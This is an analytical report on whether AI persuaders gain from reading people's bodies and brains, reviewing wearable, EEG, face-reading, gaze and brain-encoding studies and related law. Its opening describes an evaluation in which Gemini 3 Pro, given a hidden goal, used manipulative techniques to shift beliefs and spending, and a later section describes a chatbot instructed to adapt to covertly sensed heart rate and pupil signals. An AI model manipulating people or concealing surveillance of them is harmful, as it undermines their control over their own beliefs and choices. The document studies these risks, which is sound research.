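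The participants discussed public policy, finance or health with the model, which had a hidden goal. In one version, the researchers instructed it to use specific manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it the same kind of goal without those instructions and told it not to deceive people or invent information. A control group read cards that favoured one side. Everyone then reported their views and could act on them, including by committing money.

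Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques when told to, and changed people's beliefs and behaviour. The results differed between topics and countries, so a test on British voters might not show what a model could do to Indian investors. The model's use of these techniques did not consistently predict how many people it influenced. A developer that only counts them in a model's replies could therefore miss a model that is very persuasive without them.

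This evaluation had no human persuaders, so it can't show whether Gemini 3 Pro is more manipulative than a skilled person. It also compared a conversation with a set of cards, so it can't separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of conversation, which can be large even when an AI argues openly.

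## Would an AI that reads a person's body or brain during a conversation persuade better?

Louis Rosenberg, an engineer who helped pioneer augmented reality, has made one of the fullest arguments that such an AI would persuade better. *The Manipulation Problem* (Rosenberg, 2023) describes conversational AI as a threat to "epistemic agency", a person's control over their own beliefs. *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026) compares the AI to a thermostat, which repeatedly reads the temperature and switches the heater on or off to approach a target. A sponsor sets the AI's target, such as getting someone to buy a car. The AI then tries to influence the person, detects the reaction, adjusts its tactics and repeats.

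In closed-loop persuasion, the persuader measures a person's reaction and adjusts the next message to it. Rosenberg thinks it could become "the most effective form of targeted manipulation ever developed". He imagines a man in a coffeehouse wearing augmented-reality glasses, who overhears a computer-generated couple praising their new car. The man never speaks to them, but when his attention rises at a remark about the engine, they talk more about performance, and when it fades at a remark about the sound system, they drop the subject. Rosenberg adds that the AI has an advantage because it can read a real face and remember which tactics worked before, while the person sees only an invented face.

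Nita Farahany, a professor of law and philosophy at Duke University, is more concerned with who gets hold of brain data. TED's *Can AI read your mind?* (2024) opens with an office in 2035 where employees wear company earbuds with brain sensors. "It's also tracking their stress levels", Farahany says of the device. Her interview with 80,000 Hours covers companies using people's emotional states against them in negotiations. An employer who could tell that someone was anxious to settle might hold firm on pay without changing the person's mind.

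Rosenberg argues that an AI persuades better when it can adapt to replies, and that bodily signals would make the adaptation much better. The experiments with text give the first claim some support. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes the tighter loop between observing people and influencing them as a hypothesis. For the loop to work, an AI has to detect a signal, infer the person's state from it, choose a reply that suits that state, observe the reaction and learn from it.

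### What ordinary devices can sense

Sensing is the easiest step. IEEE Brain's *Marketing Application Preamble* (2024) lists movement, heart rate, blood oxygen and skin temperature among the signals smart watches record. Virtual-reality headsets track the eyes and face, partly because people use eye and face movements as controls. One HP headset measures pupil size 120 times a second but reports heart rate only once a second. An ordinary camera can also estimate a pulse from slight changes in skin colour.

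The cameras and microphones in smart glasses let an AI see and hear what the wearer sees and hears. The AI can learn a lot about the wearer's surroundings and the people in them, but little about the wearer's own face.

EEG devices are becoming smaller and cheaper, but an earphone has room for only a few electrodes. *Video-dominant emotion recognition for portable EEG-based devices* notes that studies consistently find that accuracy drops substantially when researchers both use fewer electrodes and test on new people. Most of the better results come from using 32 electrodes and testing on people whose data the model was trained on.

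### Inferring a feeling from a watch

*EmoPhone* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested how well phones and Fitbits reveal feelings in daily life. Over three years, 282 students at a Korean university used the devices for about a month at a time and answered short questionnaires several times a day, 53,139 in all. The researchers trained models to predict whether each answer was high or low. The table shows the chance that a model would score a randomly chosen high answer above a randomly chosen low one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

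| Feeling | Same person, later | New person, same year | People in another year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Arousal | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Pleasantness | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Disturbance | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

If the scores follow bell curves, 0.57 means labelling about 55% of moments correctly when half are high and half are low. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.15 with the feeling itself. Each figure slightly overstates performance because it comes from the best of many models. For new people, the researchers defined "high" by comparison with everyone else's answers. A model could therefore do better than chance by recognising people who are stressed most of the time, which would not help an AI tell whether its last remark had annoyed someone.

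The test is also harder than the persuader's task in one way, because the models mostly used summaries of the previous 15 minutes or longer, whereas an AI in conversation can record exactly when it made a remark and look for a change right afterwards.

Other studies report higher accuracy. *Are You Okay, Honey?* used smartwatch data from couples managing diabetes and reached 64% accuracy for arousal and 78% for pleasantness, where guessing gives 50%. The higher score for pleasantness is surprising, because heart rate and sweat usually indicate a feeling's intensity better than its pleasantness. The watches also recorded movement and light, so the models may have learned which activities people enjoyed. That would help in guessing someone's mood, but less in judging their reaction to an argument.

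*From Stress to Affect* (2026) tested whether models could use wrist-sensor data to distinguish high arousal from low in people they had not been trained on. A simple model got 54% right and a more flexible one got 76%. About 55% of the cases were low, so the simple model did no better than answering "low" every time. The 76% is the best evidence here that an AI could learn something substantial about a stranger from a watch, if that result holds up outside the dataset. *Take it Personally* (2026) warns that models trained in laboratories rarely work in real life, where feelings are less distinct and circumstances vary more.

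Many of the most impressive accuracy figures come from testing a model on people whose data was also used to train it. *Trustworthy Stress Detection from Wearable Sensor Signals for Preventive Anxiety Monitoring* describes a stress detector whose accuracy of more than 98% fell sharply once no one's data appeared in both the training set and the test set. *Emotion Recognition from rPPG via Physiologically Inspired Temporal Encoding* reports 66% accuracy in detecting arousal from a pulse read by camera, but its training and test sets also included the same people.

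### Detecting agreement from brain waves

A persuader would probably most want to know whether the listener agrees. Gherman and Zander (2025), in *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots*, looked for agreement in the EEG of 13 students, recorded with 64 electrodes as they read statements one word at a time. The last word determined whether a statement supported or opposed the students' moral views. For example, one statement was that Iranian women who do not cover their heads should be "imprisoned".

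Using EEG, the researchers could tell morally charged words from neutral ones 78% of the time, and false statements from true ones 66% of the time, but they could not tell whether a reader agreed or disagreed with a statement. The conditions were favourable, since they had chosen students with similar views on immigration, racism, gender equality and gay rights, and most of the statements were easy to take a side on.

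Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues then tried similar methods in spoken conversation (*Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI*, 2026). They trained an agreement detector on two volunteers as they watched a cursor jump towards or away from a target. It was right 67% of the time for one and 64% for the other. When the volunteers talked to an AI that ended some sentences with unexpected words, the detector's output fluctuated throughout and did not clearly respond to those words. Disapproving of a cursor's movement may not produce the same brain activity as disapproving of a word.

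A detector of mental effort, tested on two other volunteers, did better. As an AI gave them harder and harder words to spell, estimated effort rose clearly in one volunteer and less clearly in the other. But the words always got harder as the session went on, so tiredness could have produced the same trend. With so few people, this shows only that researchers can record EEG during a conversation and match it to the words.

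### Reading faces

An AI on a video call could see a person's face without special sensors, but psychologists have long disagreed about how much a face reveals. In a 2019 review that set out the main criticism, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues argued that facial movements alone are an unreliable guide to what people feel. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* cites a later analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 people, which tested whether people feeling any of six emotions made the expected expression, such as a scowl for anger. They did so in only about 22% of emotional episodes, and the correlation between expression and emotion was 0.31.

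Researchers on the other side argue that the critics look for too few emotions and too few expressions. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 videos, mostly from North America, Europe and Japan. Facial movements predicted at least 12 separate dimensions of what people reported feeling, with strong similarities across cultures. But the study found "massive individual differences" in experience. Its results are compatible with the weak correlations, because tens of thousands of reactions can reveal a pattern too faint to be much use with one person.

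A facial movement can be a faint signal of a particular emotion. *More than just smiling* compared 22 positive emotions and found that people were 28% more likely to raise their cheeks when amused than across the whole set. If all 22 emotions were equally common, seeing raised cheeks would increase the chance that someone was amused from 4.5% to only 5.8%. Telling pleasure from anger is easier, and would often be enough for a persuader.

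*Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* argues that many facial expressions are messages to other people. An "angry" face can convey condemnation, and a "sad" one disappointment. Reading these messages might help a persuader more than reading feelings, because a listener who scowls in disapproval is responding to what the persuader just said. But people may not bother to send such messages to a machine.

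*Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that face-reading software can misread people's emotions during a conversation. Twenty people aged 22 to 90 each had two five-minute conversations with a robot that ran on GPT-4. The software labelled 25 of their 40 expressions as disgust or anger, although people mostly reported feeling happy, calm or attentive. The researchers call this a "poker face" effect, in which people look serious because they are concentrating.

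The face-reading software identified the reported emotion 23.8% of the time, compared with 16.7% for random guessing among its six emotions. GPT-4, which analysed what people said, was right 45% of the time across a wider range of emotions. Neither figure is impressive compared with always answering "happy", which would have been right 67% of the time on the face test (14 of the 21 reports the software could have matched) and 35% of the time on the language test. The face-reading software was a fairly simple model from 2022, and newer systems may read faces better.

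### What the words already reveal

Language models make mistakes about feelings too. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) hid the emotion words in people's written accounts of their experiences and asked 14 models to fill them in. The models' guesses often didn't match the feelings people had named. So an AI that has only a listener's words misses some information about them, and a sensor could in principle supply some of it.

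How much a sensor would help depends on how accurately it identifies a listener's state compared with the listener's words. Suppose half of an AI's listeners doubt its facts and half are bored. Evidence works better on the doubters and a story works better on the bored listeners, by two points in each case. An AI that always recognised the listener's state would gain one point over an AI that chose between evidence and a story at random. Recognising the state from words 70% of the time would gain 0.4 points. Using only a watch that was right 55% of the time, as with new people in the Korean study, would gain 0.1 points.

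The AI would gain nothing by using this watch along with the person's words. When the two agree, the AI does what it would have done anyway. When they disagree, the words still have a 66% chance of being right, so the AI should ignore the watch. Real signals vary in strength, and a weak one could help the AI decide when someone's words are ambiguous, but the benefit would be small. A sensor that was right 76% of the time would be more useful than the words and would raise the gain to at least 0.52 points.

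An AI can also find out what a person thinks by asking. In an interview after one experiment, a participant said that a chatbot's points were "quite valid" but that it hadn't changed their mind because they "already had a very strong opinion". No pulse or pupil reading could show so clearly whether an argument failed because it was bad or because the listener's opinion was firm. Sensors are more useful when the listener is silent, as in Rosenberg's coffeehouse, or has a reason to hide something, as in Farahany's negotiation.

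### A chatbot with access to heart rate and pupil size

That participant was one of 24 people in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), which appears to be the only published experiment to measure persuasion by an AI that adapted to live bodily signals. Wei, Qu and colleagues at Adelaide University had each person wear the HP headset and hold four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo. The chatbot argued against the person's opinion on a subject such as education or social media, in replies of at most two sentences.

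In two of the conversations, the chatbot received data on how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during the last exchange, along with the person's resting averages for both. The researchers told it to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt without mentioning the signals. In the other two, it got neither the data nor these instructions. The participants did not learn about the sensing until halfway through.

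Before they knew, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with sensing and 2.33 without. Across all the conversations, opinions on a scale from 1 to 7 moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's side with sensing (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07). People moved at least one point towards its side in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without.

An effect of 0.57 points would be very large. It is equivalent to about 9.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, roughly what a whole conversation with an AI achieved in the study of 707 political issues. A rough measure of pulse and pupil size seems unlikely to add that much, when personal information about the listener added less than half a point. The bottom of the confidence interval, equivalent to one point on the 100-point scale, is more plausible.

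The comparison also can't show that the signals caused the difference, because the instructions changed at the same time. An AI told to work out how its listener feels and choose a suitable tone might become more persuasive even without sensor data. With sensing, 68% of the chatbot's replies contained a question, compared with 92% without it. A question can take up half of a two-sentence reply, so the chatbot probably made more claims when sensing was on. Earlier experiments found that AIs that made more claims were more persuasive.

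In a preliminary test, judges compared replies the chatbot wrote with and without the readings and the instructions. They saw signs of adaptation to emotion in 251 of 252 judgements when the chatbot had both, 38 when it had only the instructions and 7 when it had only the readings. So the chatbot used the readings, but it might have adapted just as visibly to meaningless numbers. A better control would give it the same instructions and another person's readings. The readings were also hard to interpret, because each covered the whole time from the chatbot's message to the end of the person's spoken reply and so mixed the reaction to the argument with the effort of answering.

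After the researchers told participants about the sensing, its advantage in perceived persuasiveness fell from 1.42 points to 0.33, and the remaining advantage could be due to chance. This may mean that people resist a persuader they know is monitoring them, but the drop could also have happened because these conversations always came second. There was no clear evidence that the sensing's effect on opinions shrank.

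No published experiment appears to have measured purchases, donations or compliance with requests while an AI adapted to signals from a person's body or brain. *Towards Attention-Aware Large Language Models* (2025) describes a chatbot that would respond to EEG and eye movements, with a plan to compare it with an ordinary chatbot on tasks that include making decisions. Other researchers have given language models bodily data to help people manage stress or sleep better. Their work is only indirect evidence about persuasion, because those people want the help and have no reason to resist it.

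### Choosing the moment by watching the eyes

A live signal can change a decision without revealing anything about emotion. In *Exploiting the dynamics of gaze to modulate the evaluation of risky prospects*, Le Pelley and Newell (2026) had 217 students choose between a guaranteed number of points and a 50% chance of a larger number while an eye tracker followed their gaze. On some trials, once a student had looked at the safe option for at least three-quarters of a second and the risky one for at least a quarter, the options disappeared and a message told the student to choose. On other trials, the two minimum times were swapped. So the message usually came while the student was looking at the option the researchers wanted to favour.

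The researchers adjusted the points after each choice until a student found the two options about equally attractive. 100 guaranteed points were worth as much as a 50% chance of 283 when the timing favoured the safe option, and a 50% chance of 266 when it favoured the risky one. This 17-point gap is between timings that favoured opposite options, so either one might shift the figure by only 8 or 9 points, or about 3%, compared with a randomly timed message.

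*Decision-Making in the Human-Machine Interface* gives an everyday example: a woman who has given up veal orders it because the waiter happens to arrive while she is looking at it on the menu. An earlier experiment had reported that timing a prompt to people's gaze could influence their moral choices, but the analysis excluded the 16% of trials in which their gaze never triggered the prompt. On many of those trials, people had looked only at the option they preferred. Le Pelley and Newell kept every trial, which makes their result more convincing.

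Looking at an option might make people like it more, or people might look at whatever they are leaning towards at that moment. A seller would benefit either way. This closed loop had a measured effect on choices, and it avoids the difficult step of inferring a feeling. But the students had their chins on a rest and could not see the options again before answering, and Le Pelley and Newell expect the effect mainly where people have no strong preference. An online shop could time a "buy now" button this way, but most customers could look again before pressing it.

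### Learning from the reaction

A thermostat works because its thermometer measures the temperature it controls. A persuader's sensors measure a pulse or an expression, but the persuader is trying to change a belief or prompt a purchase. An AI that learned to make people smile might cheer them up without changing their minds.

The AI would also learn slowly which tactics work. Suppose the reaction it measures correlates at 0.15 with how much a message changes someone's mind, and one tactic works better than another by half a standard deviation. The average reactions to the two tactics would then differ by only 0.075 standard deviations (0.15 × 0.5). To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the AI would need to observe about 2,800 reactions to each tactic, while conversations in the Adelaide experiment had six or seven chatbot messages.

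A company with millions of users could collect that many reactions in minutes. It would learn which tactic works better on average, or for broad types of people, but it could also learn this from what those people went on to say or buy. Learning what works on one person would take much longer, unless the signal were far more accurate. An assistant that someone wears all day for years might collect enough data, and Rosenberg's worry about an AI that remembers every earlier conversation is most plausible in that case. But the assistant would also have years of that person's words and choices to learn from.

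### Legal limits on access

The European Union's AI Act bans AI that infers emotions from biometric data in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. This ban would rule out much of what Farahany describes, but it does not extend to shops or entertainment. It also does not cover AI that infers emotions from typed words alone, because the content of a message is not biometric data. The Act separately bans manipulative techniques that seriously distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

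In the United States, legal protection for brain data depends on the state. Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People’s Privacy?* reports that four states, along with Chile, have passed laws protecting direct recordings of nerve activity. Farahany and the ethicist Marcello Ienca consider these laws too narrow, because a company can combine brain recordings with other digital data to infer someone's mental health or politics. The laws protect such inferences less than the recordings themselves. Farahany leads a committee working on a proposal for how states should regulate mental privacy, according to The Record's *What brain privacy will look like in the age of neurotech*. UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025.

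For now, companies often decide in their own terms who can use the data. Scientific American cites a 2024 review of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies, nearly all of which had complete control over the data their users provided. Most could use it as they pleased, including by selling it.

In an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Rosenberg calls for a ban on AI systems that use people's real-time emotional or verbal feedback to persuade them. Regulators would then not have to decide which signals count as brain data. But a ban that covers verbal feedback would also apply to a text chatbot that answers a user's objections, as any persuader does in ordinary conversation.

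## Can software that predicts brain responses replace the scanner?

A brain encoding model is software trained to predict the brain activity that a text, image or video would produce. A persuader could use one to estimate how an audience's brains would respond to each of a thousand messages, without the expense of scanning volunteers. This would help only if the predictions were accurate and provided information that other analysis of the messages could not.

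### How the software learns

Meta's TRIBE models are the best-known examples. *TRIBE* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, which was trained on fMRI scans of four people watching about 65 hours of film and television, mostly the sitcom *Friends*. Existing AI models converted the pictures, sound and dialogue into lists of numbers twice a second. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, then combined these numbers over time and predicted activity in 1,000 parts of the brain. Training adjusted the network to reduce the difference between its predictions and the real scans. The trained network can predict the scan for any new video.

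TRIBE came first out of 263 teams in the Algonauts 2025 competition, which tested how well models predicted the same four people's brain activity as they watched material the models had not been trained on. The correlation between predicted and measured activity averaged 0.32 for a new season of *Friends* and 0.21 for six unfamiliar films. Among those films, it ranged from 0.26 for *Pulp Fiction* to 0.17 for a silent Charlie Chaplin film.

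The leading teams' scores were very close. Scotti and Tripathy report in *Insights from the Algonauts 2025 Winners* (2025) that their team came fourth with a simple linear model, and that every top team used existing AI models to describe the content. Much of the accuracy therefore seems to come from software that was never trained on brain data.

Noise in the scans limits how accurately even a perfect model can predict them. D'Ascoli and colleagues estimated this limit, known as the noise ceiling, from two films the volunteers had watched twice. TRIBE's correlations averaged 0.54 of the ceiling. The paper describes this as 54% of the explainable variance, but the share of variance is the square of 0.54, or about 29%.

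The true share may be higher, because the formula gives the ceiling for the average of two viewings. If the researchers scored TRIBE against single viewings, which are noisier, the share would be closer to half. Either way, the share for the unfamiliar films would be less than half as large, assuming those recordings were equally noisy.

### The current version

Meta released TRIBE v2 in March 2026 and called it a "digital twin of human neural activity" (*Introducing TRIBE v2*, 2026). Researchers were still using it in November, when *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026) examined what it predicts about the senses.

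d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026), in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, trained TRIBE v2 on 452 hours of scans from 25 people and tested it on 695 others. In the dataset with the clearest recordings, its predictions correlated at nearly 0.4 with the average response of 176 people. The typical volunteer's own scan correlated with the rest of the group only half as well.

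The software predicts a group's average response better than a scan of one person does, but neuroforecasting studies scan more than one person. If one person's scan correlates with the group average at 0.2, the averaging formula implies that averaging four or five people's scans would match the software's 0.4, and averaging 25 would reach about 0.7. The software is also two to three times less accurate for deep brain regions than for the brain's surface, and those deep regions include the nucleus accumbens, the region whose activity forecast crowdfunding results.

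TRIBE v2 reproduces some well-established findings, such as which areas respond to faces and which to places. *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* (2026) found that it predicted the direction of 11 of the 14 differences measured in an earlier scanner study. Random guessing would do at least that well about 3% of the time. But a marketer choosing between two similar commercials would also need the sizes of the differences to be right, and some of the predicted differences were close to zero.

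### Making chosen brain areas respond

Researchers can also use an encoding model to search for content that it predicts will produce a particular response. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo did this with monkeys in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis* (2019). They generated strange, textured images that made chosen groups of neurons in the visual system more active than natural photographs did.

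In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) similarly trained a model on scans of five people reading 1,000 sentences, then used it to find new sentences that should raise or lower activity in the brain's language areas. The sentences had the predicted effects in people whose scans were not used to train the model.

These experiments show that researchers can use an encoding model to control brain activity as well as predict it, but neither experiment tried to alter what anyone believed, bought or did. The sentences that most excited the language areas tended to be surprising or oddly worded, which might make an advertisement harder to follow. To use this method for persuasion, someone would first have to know which activity leads to the desired choice, and the evidence from real scans is conflicting even for a single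 region.

*Inverting Foundation Models of Brain Function with Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) proposes that neuromarketers optimise messages against predicted brain activity before testing them on people. In its experiments, a language model wrote headlines, TRIBE v2 simulated the brain responses, and the researchers recovered properties of the headlines from the simulated brain maps. They acknowledge that this shows what information the software encodes, not how real brains respond.

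### Forecasting behaviour from predicted activity

The most direct test so far is *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*. The researchers ran the first minute of 48 YouTube videos through TRIBE and compared the predicted activity with the moments viewers replayed most often. After they allowed for people's tendency to replay the beginning of a video, the correlation was 0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.15. The soundtrack's loudness had a similar correlation with replays, at 0.04.

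A more flexible model trained on the predicted activity reached a much higher correlation, 0.47. The researchers got the same correlation without using the predicted activity, by predicting that each video would follow the average replay pattern of the others.

The predicted activity did not identify the more popular videos either. Its average level correlated at −0.09 with views and −0.14 with likes, neither distinguishable from zero. This is a weak test, because YouTube shows replay data only for videos already popular. The released software also covers only the brain's surface, so the researchers could not test the nucleus accumbens. Most successful forecasts from real scans are about which song or film does well, rather than which moment people rewatch.

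Rodrigues (2026), in *Predicted Cortex Is Not a Domain-General Prior*, tested how well TRIBE v2 could forecast which short videos people would later recognise. Rodrigues compared the predicted brain activity with the visual features that TRIBE v2 computes before predicting brain activity. This is the right comparison because it separates what training on brain data adds from what the video-analysis software already provides.

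| Video collection | Visual features | Predicted brain activity |
|---|---|---|
| Memento10k (499 clips) | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| VideoMem (820 clips) | 0.37 | 0.42 |

The figures are rank correlations with how memorable the clips were. Rodrigues had expected the brain predictions to outperform the visual features on Memento10k, but reports that they did worse. On VideoMem they did better, and this result held up under several checks, including compressing the visual features to make the comparison fairer. The predicted activity therefore seems to contain something useful that the forecaster could not easily extract from the visual features, but a user would not know in advance whether it would help with a new collection. A model trained on the brain predictions for VideoMem scored only 0.14 on Memento10k, against 0.45 for the visual features.

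No published study appears to have tested whether these predictions can forecast sales or persuasion, but developers are already building tools on them. *Ad Brain Scorer*, for example, uses TRIBE v2 to rate advertisements on seven "cognitive dimensions". Meta's licence allows free academic use, but commercial users need a separate arrangement, according to TUN, an education site.

Even if the software worked as intended, it would lose accuracy at two steps. Suppose its predictions correlate at 0.4 with a panel's actual brain response to a set of messages, and that response correlates at 0.45 with sales. If the predictions are related to sales only through that response, they will correlate with sales at 0.18 (0.4 × 0.45). Using the software to choose the best of ten messages would then produce about two-fifths of the sales gain from choosing with perfect scans.

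### Asking a language model instead

A persuader could skip predicting brain responses and ask a language model how people will respond. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested this in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, using 70 survey experiments with 105,165 American participants. They had GPT-4 simulate how a representative sample would answer after seeing each version of the material, then compared the simulated differences between versions with the real ones. Across 476 effects, the simulated and real differences had a correlation of 0.85, at least as good as that of human forecasters.

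This correlation is much higher than those in neuroforecasting, but it isn't directly comparable. The 476 effects come from experiments on many subjects, and some kinds of material have much larger effects than others. A model could get a high correlation by recognising those kinds and still be poor at ranking ten similar appeals for the same charity. GPT-4 might also have seen some of the published results during training.

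Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, reduced the second problem by using only results that became public after the models' training data ended. The models read study plans, mostly for randomised trials, and forecast the effects without internet access. GPT-6 Astra's forecasts for 862 effects from 21 papers were typically off by 0.053 standard deviations. Their average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for always predicting the average effect in the other papers and 0.040 for always predicting no effect.

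The best model's squared error was about 39% lower than the simple average's. In the studies where Vivalt could correct for random error in the published results, the reduction was about 55%. These forecasts are more relevant to persuasion than most neuroforecasting because they concern the influence of an intervention, not just the popularity of a product. But economic programmes differ from one another more than rival versions of an advertisement do.

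Some researchers remain sceptical of simulated participants. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) argues that simulated answers can look like real survey data without getting the effect of a treatment right. This objection doesn't apply to Vivalt's test, which scores forecasts against measured effects.

Language models can also learn from far more people than encoding models can. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained one on 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people in 210 experiments. After this training, the model's predictions for new studies matched the spread of human answers 26% better than before, and 13% better than GPT-4o's. TRIBE v2 learned from 25 people, and its training data didn't include what they later chose.

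Nobody appears to have compared the two approaches on the same messages. The language model would start with an advantage on text, because TRIBE v2 gets its information about words from Llama 3.2, a small model from 2024 far weaker than GPT-6 Astra.

### What a prediction from content cannot contain

A person's real brain response depends on the message and on the person's state at that moment, including mood, tiredness and what they were just thinking about. If x is the message and z is the state, the response is

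measured response = g(x, z).

An encoding model receives only the message, so its output is

predicted response = f(x),

which approximates the average of g(x, z) over the people and states in its training data. Two people who read the same sentence get the same prediction, even if one is delighted and the other has just lost a job. The prediction holds nothing about the audience's present state that the message and the training data lack. A live scan might hold such information, so the software cannot replace a scanner for the closed-loop persuasion that Rosenberg fears.

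d'Ascoli and colleagues could improve TRIBE v2's predictions for a particular person by training it further on up to an hour of that person's scans. This captures stable differences between people, but the prediction for one person would still be the same on a good day and a bad one.

The model in *EEG-World* (2026) forecasts a viewer's brain waves from their recent brain activity as well as the video. Its forecasts for individual viewers had correlations 12% higher than those of a simpler model that also used both. But a linear encoding model followed the average response across viewers more closely. Averaging removes the part of the signal that depends on each viewer's state, and software can't get that part from the video without a recording.

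Losing the individual part of the brain response matters little for forecasting a market, because neuroforecasting uses the average response. The predicted average is a summary of the message that anyone with the message and the software can calculate. A forecaster with unlimited data on how earlier messages performed would gain nothing from the predicted brain activity, because they could learn any useful pattern directly from the content.

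A good summary can help a great deal when there is little data. Suppose a charity has made 200 short films about a new cause but has donation results for only 30. Twenty features of the films, such as pace, faces and music, together account for 40% of the variation in donations. A predicted brain score that combines those features accounts for 20%.

If the charity fits all twenty features to its 30 results, it will overfit, and its forecasts for the other films will be worse than guessing the average. Fitted alone, the brain score would account for about 14% of the variation in results among new films. The score helps because its feature weights were already set in earlier brain research. But a language model's forecast could help in the same way, and the charity should try that first because it requires no donation results.

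If the charity had 10,000 results, the twenty features would account for almost the full 40%. The brain score would add nothing, because it is calculated from the same features.

Large advertisers are closer to this second situation. *Ad experiments can help predict which campaigns drive additional sales* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes research on 2,226 randomised advertising experiments at Meta, which used results from some of them to predict how many extra purchases or other responses different campaigns would cause. *Half of Kroger's Meta and DV360 spend went to low-converting ads* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a model from the advertising company Vidmob sorted the grocery chain Kroger's advertisements into high and low performers with 81% accuracy on unseen data. That figure comes from the vendor and concerns purchase rates, not whether the advertisements caused the purchases. The randomised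 experiments do measure that influence, and an encoding model trained on people watching *Friends* would add little to them.

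## Does the record limit AI, or only the methods tried so far?

Brain and body data have so far told persuaders little that they could not learn from people's words, purchases and reactions to live tests. It is tempting to conclude that an AI would gain little from them too. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. When researchers have compared brain and body measures with good surveys, sales records or experiments, the measures have added little to forecasts of what people will do.
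2. Those comparisons were a fair test of what the measures can add.
3. An AI that used similar measures on the people it talks to would run into much the same limits.
4. A measure makes a persuader more effective only by improving its decisions about what to say, when to say it and to whom.
5. Therefore, such measures would make an AI only slightly more persuasive.

Premise 1 holds up fairly well. The main exceptions are the German supermarket study and the preregistered news study, in which scans improved forecasts that already used other data. Neither study compared scans with live tests or with the records of a large online platform.

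Premise 4 is nearly true by definition. One exception is that a device might affect people just by being there. Someone who believes an AI can read their pulse may trust it more, or argue with it more, even if the readings are useless, but a fake sensor would have the same effect.

So the argument depends mostly on whether the studies were a fair test and whether an AI would face the same limits.

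### Why the studies may understate the gain

Most studies scanned too few people. In the film experiment, the average accumbens activity of 32 volunteers correlated at about 0.46 with internet users' preferences, but that average had a reliability of only 0.44. Dividing 0.46 by √0.44 gives 0.69, the correlation expected from a very large panel. The brain signal would then account for 48% of the variation in preferences instead of 21%. This estimate is very rough, because the same correction turns the confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.69 into 0.24 to 1.04, and no correlation can exceed 1.

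Even a signal that good would not transform advertising. If it predicted a message's influence as well as it predicted preferences, adding it to a live test that correlates 0.80 with influence would increase the gain from choosing the best of ten messages by about 7%. An AI company could collect brain data from millions of people only through wearable devices, which can't measure activity in the nucleus accumbens.

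Averaging can also hide useful information. Suppose a strong reaction to a warning predicts that people will act on it in one half of an audience (a correlation of 0.4) and that they won't in the other half (−0.4). Across the whole audience the correlation is about zero, so a researcher would conclude that the reaction predicts nothing. Ahn and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared active and inactive people's responses to messages about exercise. A month of observing someone would show an AI which pattern applied to them.

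Neuromarketers mostly test finished advertisements, whereas an AI in conversation could use a bodily signal at every reply, and small gains might add up. The closest evidence is that software that picked the most promising reply at each turn made commercial models only slightly more persuasive. A weak bodily signal would probably add less.

The biggest gap in the record is that nobody has studied one person for months. Suppose an assistant tries to influence its wearer 20 times a day, and its sensor readings correlate at 0.15 with how well each remark worked. It would need about 5,600 remarks, or nine months, to find out which of two tactics works better on that person if their effects differ by half a standard deviation. A long relationship therefore makes sensors more useful, but it also makes listening more useful. If the wearer's spoken replies correlate at 0.4 with how well a remark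 worked, the assistant could learn the same thing from them in under six weeks.

An AI could also analyse recordings more thoroughly than small academic teams have. This would help only if the recordings contain information the teams missed, and if there are enough recordings to find it. The more flexible model in the preregistered news study failed because it had too few articles to learn from. Millions of smartwatch users could provide enough heart-rate data, but smartwatches don't record brain activity.

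### Why the studies may overstate it

Small studies tend to be published when their results are impressive. With 36 films or songs, a correlation must be at least 0.33 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation is 0.11, as the pooled analysis of 16 datasets suggests, every significant positive result from a study of that size is at least three times the true value.

Laboratories also make reactions easier to read. A volunteer in a scanner has nothing else to look at, while a person wearing a smartwatch may be climbing stairs, drinking coffee or talking. Most studies also compared scans with answers from the same few dozen volunteers, and those answers reveal much less about a person than an AI knows halfway through a conversation with them.

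Most of the successful forecasts concern films, songs, groceries and news articles, which people choose quickly and with little at stake. A moment of pleasure may decide whether someone clicks on a film, but it seems less likely to decide what they think about abortion, where they have reasons, friends who agree with them and a history of stating their view. AI has also moved opinions about presidential candidates much less than opinions about unfamiliar policies. If firm beliefs are harder to move, a signal that predicts film choices could be useless for changing them.

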